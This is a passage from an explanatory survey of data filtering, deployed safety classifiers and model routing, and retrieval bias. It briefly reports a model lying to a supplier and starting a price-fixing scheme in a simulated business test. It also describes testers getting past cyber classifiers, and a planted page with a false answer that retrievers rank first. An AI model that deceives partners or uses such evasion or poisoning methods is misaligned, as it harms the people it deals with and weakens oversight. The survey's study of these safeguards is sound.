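*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) points to the same cause in other methods of reducing toxicity. The researchers took GPT-2, which was already pretrained, and either trained it further on non-toxic comments or steered its outputs away from toxicity. One steering method roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all the methods rely on. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake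 it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of the groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on such labels would have the same problem.

### Whether models need some harmful text

Some researchers argue that filtering out toxic text can be a mistake even if the filter is accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so adding toxic text didn't reduce the clean text. They then applied several common methods for making a model less toxic. The table gives toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen, a test about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100:

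| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic, though only slightly with simple fine-tuning. The benefit with steering peaked when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

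Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way. Li and colleagues argue that a model must read enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other things. They define a feature's *entanglement* as the largest value of |v·w|, where v is the feature's direction and w is the direction of any other feature, both with length 1. If the entanglement is 0, pushing along v leaves every other feature unchanged. If it is 1, some other feature moves by the same amount. A model with more features than dimensions can't keep them all separate. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features with little training data were the most entangled, and giving them more data reduced this. Adding 4chan text to the language model's training data also let simple classifiers detect toxicity more accurately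 from its internal activity.

Strong steering produced the most dramatic figure, 2.6, but also made that model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The weak steering result is better evidence, because it brought the 4chan model's score below that of the strongly steered clean model with much less damage to its predictions. 4chan is also more informal and argumentative than C4, so some of the benefit may come from exposure to that style rather than to toxicity.

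In 2025, Maini and colleagues proposed keeping harmful documents in rewritten form instead of deleting them. They had a language model rewrite the documents to explain why the content is harmful, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted a marker into harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the earlier project, tested when to introduce this material. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and added the rewritten material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

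Under ordinary sampling, models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue a harmful prompt, and models that got the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely. This is evidence against deleting harmful text without replacing it. It doesn't show that raw harmful text is useful, because the safer models had learned from explanations and refusals that the safe-only models never saw.

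These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where deletion worked well. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering affects precise knowledge and attitudes differently. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no particular facts and can emerge from ordinary text. Filtering should therefore work for precise knowledge but may backfire for attitudes. They present this as speculation, and it rests on comparing experiments that also differed in their models, data and tests.

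Removing knowledge from training data can make a model easier or harder to control, depending on how the data is filtered. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. Models trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models only need to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so a model has to understand how people use them.

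The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

### Unsafe images from filtered data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering on image generators by training the same model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.9 million AI-generated images, of which a safety classifier flagged 1.2% for content such as violence, nudity or weapons. They made one version of this dataset with no flagged images and others with up to 9.6% flagged. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

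Unsafe images made up 26.4% of the output at the highest level of contamination, 20.6% with the original data, and 16.6% when the training set contained no flagged images. The differences came entirely from the unsafe prompts; with harmless prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe whatever the training data.

The remaining 16.6% might have come from unsafe images that the classifier missed. To check, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all considered safe, discarding another 14.7% of the data. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they switched to real photographs and other web images, filtered with the original classifier, it rose to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can probably combine things it has learned from safe images into unsafe ones. For example, a model that has seen people, knives and red liquid might be able to draw a violent picture without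 having seen one.

Sexual content and nudity responded most clearly to the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that sexual content and nudity depend on knowledge of what specific things look like, while hate and self-harm depend on how a viewer interprets a scene. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and attitudes, though hate and self-harm may also be harder for classifiers to recognise.

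Filtering did not systematically reduce image quality, as measured by realism, match to the prompt and predicted human preference. All three measures summarise thousands of pictures, so a change like the one OpenAI found with "a ceo" could easily go undetected.

Fine-tuning also reduced the filter's benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers considered safe, and every model became less safe. The rate for the model trained without flagged images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the model trained on the most contaminated data, but the gap shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

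## Safety classifiers and routers in front of deployed models

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data withholds knowledge from every user, including those with good reasons to ask for it. A developer can instead leave the knowledge in the model and filter the requests. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, and a router that sends flagged requests to a weaker model.

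### From a score to an answer

Suppose a programmer pastes a crash report into Fable 5 and asks whether an attacker could exploit the bug. As the model processes the request, a *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks for signs of a cyberattack. The probe screens all traffic. If it flags something, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the second classifier on cyber conversations that break its rules, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself.

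O'Brien and colleagues used a similar two-stage design to filter training documents. The design also suits live traffic, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. The probe flags 2% of the harmless requests and 95 of the harmful ones. The second classifier then blocks 5% of the harmless requests it receives and 90% of the harmful ones. It runs on only about 20,000 requests, and the system blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, along with 85 or 86 harmful ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests are still harmless because harmful requests are so rare. The second classifier never receives the five harmful requests that the probe missed, so a developer has reason to make the probe oversensitive.

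Products handle blocked requests differently. Yelp's assistant sends a prewritten reply. Anthropic's apps rerun the request on one of the company's Opus models as a fallback, show a notice, and label the answer with that model's name. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason code by default, but can opt in to the fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* explains that those two models refuse, with no fallback, when someone tries to extract their internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy.

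OpenAI has added a delay as another option. When a request to GPT-5.6 in Codex, its coding tool, needs a further safety check, the user sees a message and waits. The answer then either continues or is replaced by a notice that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra check on all of that account's requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject.

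A fallback reduces risk only if the second model is worse at the dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, the original fallback for Fable 5, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This is roughly right for some tasks. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit against the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. But on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Falling back to Opus removes little capability for that kind of work, so any protection has to come mainly from Opus's own safeguards, which can block the request a second time.

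### How often the classifiers fire

Fable 5's cyber classifiers follow a design that Anthropic calls *constitutional classifiers* because their training data come from a written list of rules about what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the method raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced a second version, which combined a probe with a larger classifier, and reported a refusal rate of 0.05%.

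The figures for Fable 5 are harder to compare, because each has a different denominator:

| What Anthropic counted at launch | Share |
|---|---|
| Sensitive but harmless prompts refused, through the API | 0.01% |
| Sensitive but harmless prompts refused, on claude.ai | 0.49% |
| User sessions with at least one fallback | under 5% |
| Trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, that fell back | 20.9% |
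| Conversations that fell back in tests designed to elicit misuse | over half |
| Attempts at ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, that the safeguards flagged | 99.3% |

Only the first two rows measure errors on requests known to be harmless. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic counted how often the model declined to engage. If a classifier diverted a harmless question to Opus and Opus answered it, the test may have counted that as a success. So classifiers could have diverted many harmless questions even if the refusal rate was near zero.

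The session figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. It also can't be compared directly with a rate per request. If a session contained 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, a session rate of 5% would correspond to a request rate of about 0.26%. This conversion is rough because real flags come in clusters.

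Averages over all users also hide large differences between kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic programming and system tasks, about a fifth of Fable 5's trials fell back, compared with under 5% of user sessions. It is unclear how many of those trials were false positives, because some of the tasks may really concern security and long tasks give the classifiers more chances to fire. Even so, the average for user sessions would have given programmers a poor idea of what to expect.

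A rough estimate of the launch classifier's imprecision on biology can be inferred from the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update was meant to let through everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, while still catching harmful and dual-use research. If it still caught everything it was supposed to, at most about 15% of the earlier fallbacks were requests that Anthropic still wanted to block. Calling the rest mistakes would be slightly unfair, since the company had initially chosen to block nearly all biology.

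Cybersecurity seems to have remained the harder subject for classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* lists biology, copying attempts and the development of frontier language models, but not cybersecurity, as the categories with the company's lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't give the rates.

OpenAI has been even less specific. In *Cybersecurity checks*, part of its developer documentation, it says it expects its safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic and warns that they may occasionally flag legitimate research.

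### GPT-5.3-Codex and the unannounced switch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which it defines as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this classification as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which the company considered necessary but not sufficient evidence of High capability.

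OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes new safeguards, including classifiers that monitor traffic for suspicious activity. The company gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, because the person asking might want to repair the software or attack it. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers could affect legitimate security work while it was still calibrating them, and offered professionals a way to regain access by verifying their identity.

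In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a blog post from late April, Vaughan (2026) reports that the system sent each flagged request in full to GPT-5.2, an older model with less skill in cybersecurity. After repeated flags, it sent all of a user's requests there until the user completed verification or the restriction expired.

By April, users could see a notice when their requests were rerouted, but in the first days some evidently could not. On February 12, a paying user noticed that the model had become slower in the afternoon and that its answers felt different. The user turned on detailed logging, and the log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had responded. The user posted the log under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, another user quoted a notice in which the company said it planned to add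 rerouting alerts to all versions of Codex. The same user complained that false triggers were locking people out. Some of the false flags apparently came from a bug, which OpenAI then fixed.

These individual reports don't establish how many people OpenAI flagged in error, but they show how an unannounced switch can mislead people about the main model. Anyone using a flagged account that afternoon to compare GPT-5.3-Codex with a rival would have been testing GPT-5.2, so an angry review of GPT-5.3-Codex might have described the older model.

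### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with two different kinds of safeguard. One visibly routed requests to Opus 4.8 when classifiers flagged them for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Anthropic explained in its announcement that it had tuned these classifiers to be broad because it wanted to release the model soon and narrower ones would take more time. It also considered an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal.

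The fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, such as the design of AI chips or the infrastructure for very large training runs, triggered no switch and no notice. According to the original system card passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguards would "limit effectiveness" by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

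If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, and nearly all of the 0.03% came from them, then at least 30% of their requests would have received a deliberately weakened answer. They probably sent much more than average, which would lower the figure; at ten times the average, it would be 3%. Either way, the people most likely to be studying how well Fable 5 could do AI research were also the most likely to get weakened answers.

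Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule mostly restrains developers who are willing to follow it, while a technical safeguard would also slow down those who aren't.

Willison thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind, and he objected to a model that would secretly spoil its answers on a subject where the company had its own interests. The researcher Sayash Kapoor pointed out that outsiders evaluating the model couldn't tell a failure from a block. If an evaluator sets Fable 5 a hundred tasks on training infrastructure and it fails forty, a visible fallback lets the evaluator set aside the tasks that Opus answered and see how Fable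 5 did on the others. If the fallback is hidden, anywhere from none to all of the forty failures could be due to the safeguard rather than the model's limits, and rerunning the test wouldn't show how many.

Visible safeguards help outside testers check whether a behaviour came from the underlying model. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, reported that Fable 5 had lied to a supplier and started a price-fixing scheme. Anthropic could attribute this behaviour entirely to the underlying model because no part of the test triggered a fallback. An outside tester could not have checked that statement if the safeguards in that domain had been silent. The hidden safeguards could also cause strange behaviour themselves. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, although Anthropic worked on this problem before launch.

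Anthropic reversed course within two days, revising the system card on June 11 so that flagged requests about frontier model development would also fall back to an Opus model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces the company's announcement that the change would begin that week and make the safeguard visible like the others. The company also expected to flag more harmless requests once the safeguards were visible. One plausible explanation is that a visible switch gives people information about the classifier's threshold, so the developer needs to leave a wider margin. Another is that weakening the answer to a borderline question does less obvious damage than replacing the model, or at least draws fewer complaints.

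Anthropic accepted more false positives so that people could see and report errors. This is clearly an improvement for evaluators, but less obviously one for an engineer with a harmless question about training infrastructure. Even so, the engineer may well find an honest answer from Opus 4.8 more useful than a quietly degraded one from Fable 5.

Anthropic kept changing the filters after that. At the end of June, it added a cyber classifier to stop a particular kind of misuse, and acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The August update made the biology filter less strict. By the autumn, biology requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 were falling back to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. A request that Fable 5 answered in early June might therefore go to another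 model in July, and one about a blood test might go to another model in July but not in September. Differences in the model's logs across those months could reflect changes in the filters as well as in the requests.

### What disappears from the main model's record

A single flag can divert more than the request that caused it. After a fallback, Anthropic's apps stay on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger the same classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Someone who asks one flagged question about a virus and then ten ordinary ones about formatting a report may get all eleven answers from Opus. The account-level rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was broader and could divert all of a security professional's requests, including those unrelated to security.

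The systems' behavior is documented, but their effect on the main model's usage data is inferred. The selection formula gives a rough idea of its size. If 2% of requests concern security, and the system diverts 60% of these and 1% of all others, security's share of the requests that the main model answers falls from 2% to about 0.8%. A developer who used those answers to find out what people want from the model, or where it goes wrong, would see less than half the security work that people brought to it. The remaining security requests would also skew towards simple questions that don't look dangerous.

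The fallback model's record changes in the opposite direction. Many of the requests diverted to it concern security or virology, and many are hard to judge. If the developer doesn't separate these from the requests people sent to Opus directly, Opus may appear to refuse more often or to have riskier users than before, even though the model hasn't changed.

Deployed systems have an advantage over the bail and lending decisions discussed earlier, because developers can keep blocked requests and review them later. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and reviewers could in principle read a sample of blocked requests and relabel them. The logs can't contain the answer Fable 5 would have given or the user's reaction to it. Both companies also invite people to report mistaken blocks. These reports give the developer some direct evidence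 for loosening a filter, but only from people who notice the block and choose to report it. If the system switches models without telling users, there may be no reports. A developer who attributed a low rating after a fallback to Fable 5 would also be mistaken, because Opus wrote the answer.

Later models may inherit the gap, depending on what the developer trains them on. A company that trained its next model on ordinary usage would give it fewer examples of the diverted subjects, and perhaps fewer examples of careful answers to borderline questions. This follows from the formula but hasn't been observed. For Fable 5, Anthropic has promised not to train new Claude models on the traffic it retains under the 30-day rule, so this traffic can't pass the gap on directly. Anthropic could also cover missing subjects with examples written for the purpose, as it did when it trained the classifiers.

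A more serious possibility is that the main model goes untested on the inputs it receives when a filter fails. A developer who tested only the complete product could easily miss this. In about 440 of Anthropic's simulated investigations, which tried to elicit misuse with the safeguards on, over half of the conversations with Fable 5 fell back to Opus. The good results are therefore partly due to Opus and the classifiers, and are much weaker evidence of how Fable 5 would respond to the same requests if the classifiers didn't flag them.

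Filters can miss harmful requests or catch them late. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got Fable 5 to answer individual offensive cyber questions within a few hours of receiving access to the model's safeguards, but had not reliably got it through long tasks when Anthropic published its results. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of fairly simple cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the main model had often been working on the task for some time before the block.

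Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations and its main alignment assessment on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. In a separate test of harmful requests, the model's responses were harmless 97.1% of the time, almost the same as Fable 5's 96.9% through the API. For this developer and this model, these results mostly resolve the worry about an untested main model when the harmful requests are ordinary ones. They are weaker evidence about requests that get past a classifier, because those requests looked harmless to the classifier, and the main model may misjudge them too if it relies on similar clues. Measuring that would require a test set of harmful requests the classifier missed, run on the main model with no filters in front of it.

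## Retrieval as a filter on what a model reads

A safety classifier controls whether the main model gets a request, and a retriever controls what the model can consult when it answers. If the model never learned a fact, as with O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered biology text, the retrieved passages may be its only source.

### From a collection to k passages

*Keyword retrieval* scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection and to words that occur often in the passage, and it adjusts for the passage's length. A search for "nopales" finds menus that use that word but misses one that uses only "cactus".

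*Dense retrieval* compares vectors, so it can match "nopales" with "cactus". But an embedding model converts each passage into a single vector, or list of numbers, before anyone has asked a question, and that vector may barely reflect a detail that matters to a later question.

Many systems add a *reranker*, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the pair. Scoring a whole collection this way would take too long, so the reranker scores only a short list, often the top 100 passages from the first search. The system then passes the k highest-scoring passages to the main model. A reranker can move a passage from 90th place to first, but it can't recover one that the first search left off the list.

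### The ceiling that recall sets

*Recall at k* is the share of relevant passages that are among the top k. If each question has exactly one relevant passage, it is also the share of questions for which the main model receives the evidence. Call this share R. Let a1 be the main model's accuracy when it has the evidence and a0 its accuracy when it doesn't and has to rely on what it learned in training. The accuracy of the whole system is

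accuracy = R·a1 + (1 − R)·a0

With R = 0.8, a1 = 0.9 and a0 = 0.3, the system answers 78% of questions correctly. A main model that never made a mistake on retrieved evidence would raise this only to 86%. The other 14% are questions for which the retriever missed the evidence and the model answered incorrectly without it.

Recall is often lower than 0.8. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested six dense retrievers on questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, searching 2.7 million passages. Recall at 10 ranged from 41% to 75%. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini answered 88.0% of questions correctly when given a document containing the answer, and GPT-4o answered 93.6%. These figures come from different questions, so combining them is only illustrative. With a recall of 75% and a0 = 0.3, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o would add about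 4 points of accuracy, while keeping GPT-4o mini and raising recall to 90% would add almost 9.

A larger k raises recall, but it also lengthens the prompt, which may lower a1 by making the model use the evidence less well. The value of a0 can also change, because when the right passage is missing, the model usually receives other passages in its place, and a misleading one can leave it worse off than no passage at all. Questions that need several passages are harder. If a question needs two, and each has an independent 80% chance of reaching the model, the model receives both only 64% of the time.

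### Documents that never come up

Recall at k is an average over questions, so it doesn't reveal whether the retriever keeps missing the same documents. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed measuring each document's chances directly. They run a large set of queries, Q, and count how often a document d appears in the top k. In the version that Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) give in *T-Retrievability*, the document's *retrievability* is

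r(d) = (number of queries in Q that return d in the top k) / |Q|

Azzopardi and Vinay's companion paper, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (2024), compares a query to a bus route. The ranked documents are the stops, and the user gets off after k of them. A document is easy to reach if it ranks near the top for many queries.

The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, sums up how unequal the scores are. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) gives the formula. With N documents sorted from least to most retrievable, and r_i the score of the i-th,

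G = Σ (2i − N − 1)·r_i / (N · Σ r_i)

G is 0 if all documents are equally retrievable. It approaches 1 in a large collection if a single document takes every place.

As an example, imagine a travel assistant with five documents. The developer runs ten queries with k = 2, so there are 20 places to fill:

| Document | Queries that return it | r | 2i − N − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry notice | 0 | 0.0 | −4 | 0.0 |
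| Bus fares | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Museum hours | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Hotel list | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| City overview | 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |

The products add up to 4.4, and N times the sum of the scores is 5 × 2.0 = 10, so G = 4.4 / 10 = 0.44. If one of the ten queries asked when the last ferry leaves, the main model had to answer it without the ferry notice.

A city overview may be relevant to more questions than a list of bus fares, so the inequality isn't necessarily a fault. Chang and colleagues raise this objection to the usual way of using the Gini coefficient. They ran 101,093 real Bing queries on 8.8 million passages, using a version of the score that gives more credit for higher ranks. BM25 was less equal than a dense retriever, with a Gini coefficient of 0.473 against 0.399. When they grouped the queries into 5,000 topics and averaged the coefficient over topics, BM25 was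 slightly more equal, at 0.288 against 0.297. Which retriever treats documents more equally can therefore depend on how the researcher groups the queries.

The geometry of dense retrieval can also limit which passages a model sees. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that as vectors get more dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, while most points rarely are. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case, from a test that ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages and retrieved 10 passages for each query. The queries could retrieve at most 69,800 different passages, so any retriever would leave out at least 30%. One variant of the paper's model, which used a simple method of building vectors that the paper argues against, left out 97.45%.

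Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for documents like the ferry notice on a large scale. They took subjects with Wikipedia pages, such as a particular St. Martin's Church, and used related subjects, such as Romanesque architecture, as queries. The retriever ranked the first paragraph of the church's page against 799 unrelated paragraphs, and succeeded if it placed that paragraph in the top 50. Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, succeeded about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for picking at random.

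The test is harsh because someone looking for the church would probably mention more than its style. The more useful result is that a simple model could use a subject's vector to predict how often the retriever would find it, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.78. A developer could therefore identify which documents the retriever is likely to miss before any user asks about them. Adding background text from Wikipedia to such documents improved the retrievers' scores on three benchmarks by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality.

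### What retrievers rank higher

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested which features of a document affect its rank. They turned facts from Wikipedia articles into questions and, for each question, built a pair of documents that both contained the answer but differed in one respect. Each test used 250 questions. The dense retrievers tended to give higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the answer near the beginning, spelled a name exactly as the question did, or repeated the name. For the question "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", a single sentence saying it is an episode of *The Simpsons* scored higher than the same sentence followed by a plot summary.

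These features do little harm when both documents contain the answer, so another test combined them to favor a document without it. That document repeated the name at the start and then mentioned it again. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The best of eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in 8.0% of pairs and the worst in 0.4%, while choosing at random would give 50%.

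These pairs are artificial, and splitting documents into chunks should make buried answers less common. But web pages that repeat a product's name without saying much about it are easy to find, and someone could write one to mislead a model. When the researchers added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers ranked it above the document with the true answer every time. The paper reports that language models given the false document were 34% less accurate than with no document.

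Some of these preferences probably come from training data. Developers train many dense retrievers on pairs of queries and passages that annotators have marked as relevant, and annotators judge only a small part of a collection. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) argue that a retriever also learns what relevant passages generally look like, whatever the query. The marked passages then work rather like a quality classifier's reference set.

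To show that this can happen, the researchers put the marker "[X]" at the start of 90% of relevant training documents and 10% of the others. After training, the retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents without the marker, while BM25 did not. In real training data, documents judged relevant tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Niche, fragmentary or very technical documents are more often left unjudged.

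Valentini and colleagues then scored Wikipedia paragraphs by how much they resembled the relevant ones. They matched paragraphs from the top tenth with otherwise similar paragraphs from the bottom tenth, and had a language model write queries for both. Three leading dense retrievers found the top group substantially more easily. BM25 showed a much smaller gap, so harder paragraphs or queries can't explain most of the difference. A repair note that assumes the reader knows the machine could likewise rank below a general introduction.

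### Machine-written text

Dense retrievers may also rank text by language models above text by people. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections, then searched the originals and rewrites together. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which, and judged the two versions equally relevant in 98% to 100% of cases.

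Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the main results and added retrievers that hadn't been through the usual last stage of training. That stage uses MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries with passages marked as relevant. The table gives the share of 300 queries about scientific claims for which each system put a relevant document first, by who wrote it:

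| System | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| BM25, then a reranker (monoT5) | 19.7% | 39.7% |
| ANCE, a dense retriever | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Contriever before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| Contriever after MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |

Contriever's preference between human-written and machine-written text reversed after training on MS MARCO. In the first collection, a difference of 5 points is only 15 queries, so a single result isn't strong evidence, but the same reversal occurred on 7,830 questions from the second. Results varied among other retrievers without this training, and one strongly favoured machine-written text in the first collection but human-written text in the second.

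Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance judgments favoured machine-written text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedders gave mixed results, and one favoured human-written text on most datasets. The first five still favoured machine-written passages after the researchers made them longer, so the preference for short text doesn't fully explain the result.

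Researchers disagree about why retrievers favor machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference to low perplexity, meaning that machine-written text is easier for a language model to predict. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring perplexity with the retriever's own network and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are also more predictable than the rest of the collection, but predictability correlated with the retrievers' scores at only 0.02 to 0.03. They also found that the direction in vector space that separates relevant from irrelevant passages roughly matches the one that separates machine-written from human-written text. Removing that component from the vectors reduced the preference.

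In these experiments the two versions contain the same facts, so the main model gets the same information when the retriever chooses the machine-written one. The human author loses readers, but the main model is worse off only if machine-written pages contain more errors than the pages they displace.

### Sets of documents that no query returns

A different limit applies to any retriever that uses one vector per document, however well its developer trains it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions, d, the vectors need if every possible set of k documents out of n is to be the top k for some query. They required each document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, and proved that

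(n choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The left side is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query vector, and the margin forces these vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. A sphere in d dimensions can hold only a limited number of vectors that far apart.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The practical requirement is higher, and web-scale systems usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The researchers also adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, without any text. Extrapolating from much smaller experiments, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for every pair only in collections of up to about 4 million documents.

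Weller and colleagues argue that queries increasingly call for combinations of documents with little in common, as when people join conditions with "or" or AI agents issue searches with five or more conditions. This is their reply to the objection that nobody will ever ask for most of these sets.

The LIMIT test has 50,000 short documents listing things that people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents. The best embedders placed barely 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 placed almost all of them there. In a version with 46 documents, the embedders still left some correct documents out of their top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents at once.

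Vectors with only 12 dimensions can solve the small version if someone fits them directly, so the proof doesn't explain these failures by real embedders with far more dimensions. Keyword search isn't a general solution either. When the researchers replaced the words in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and one leading embedder's by 39%.

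### Source choice in AI search

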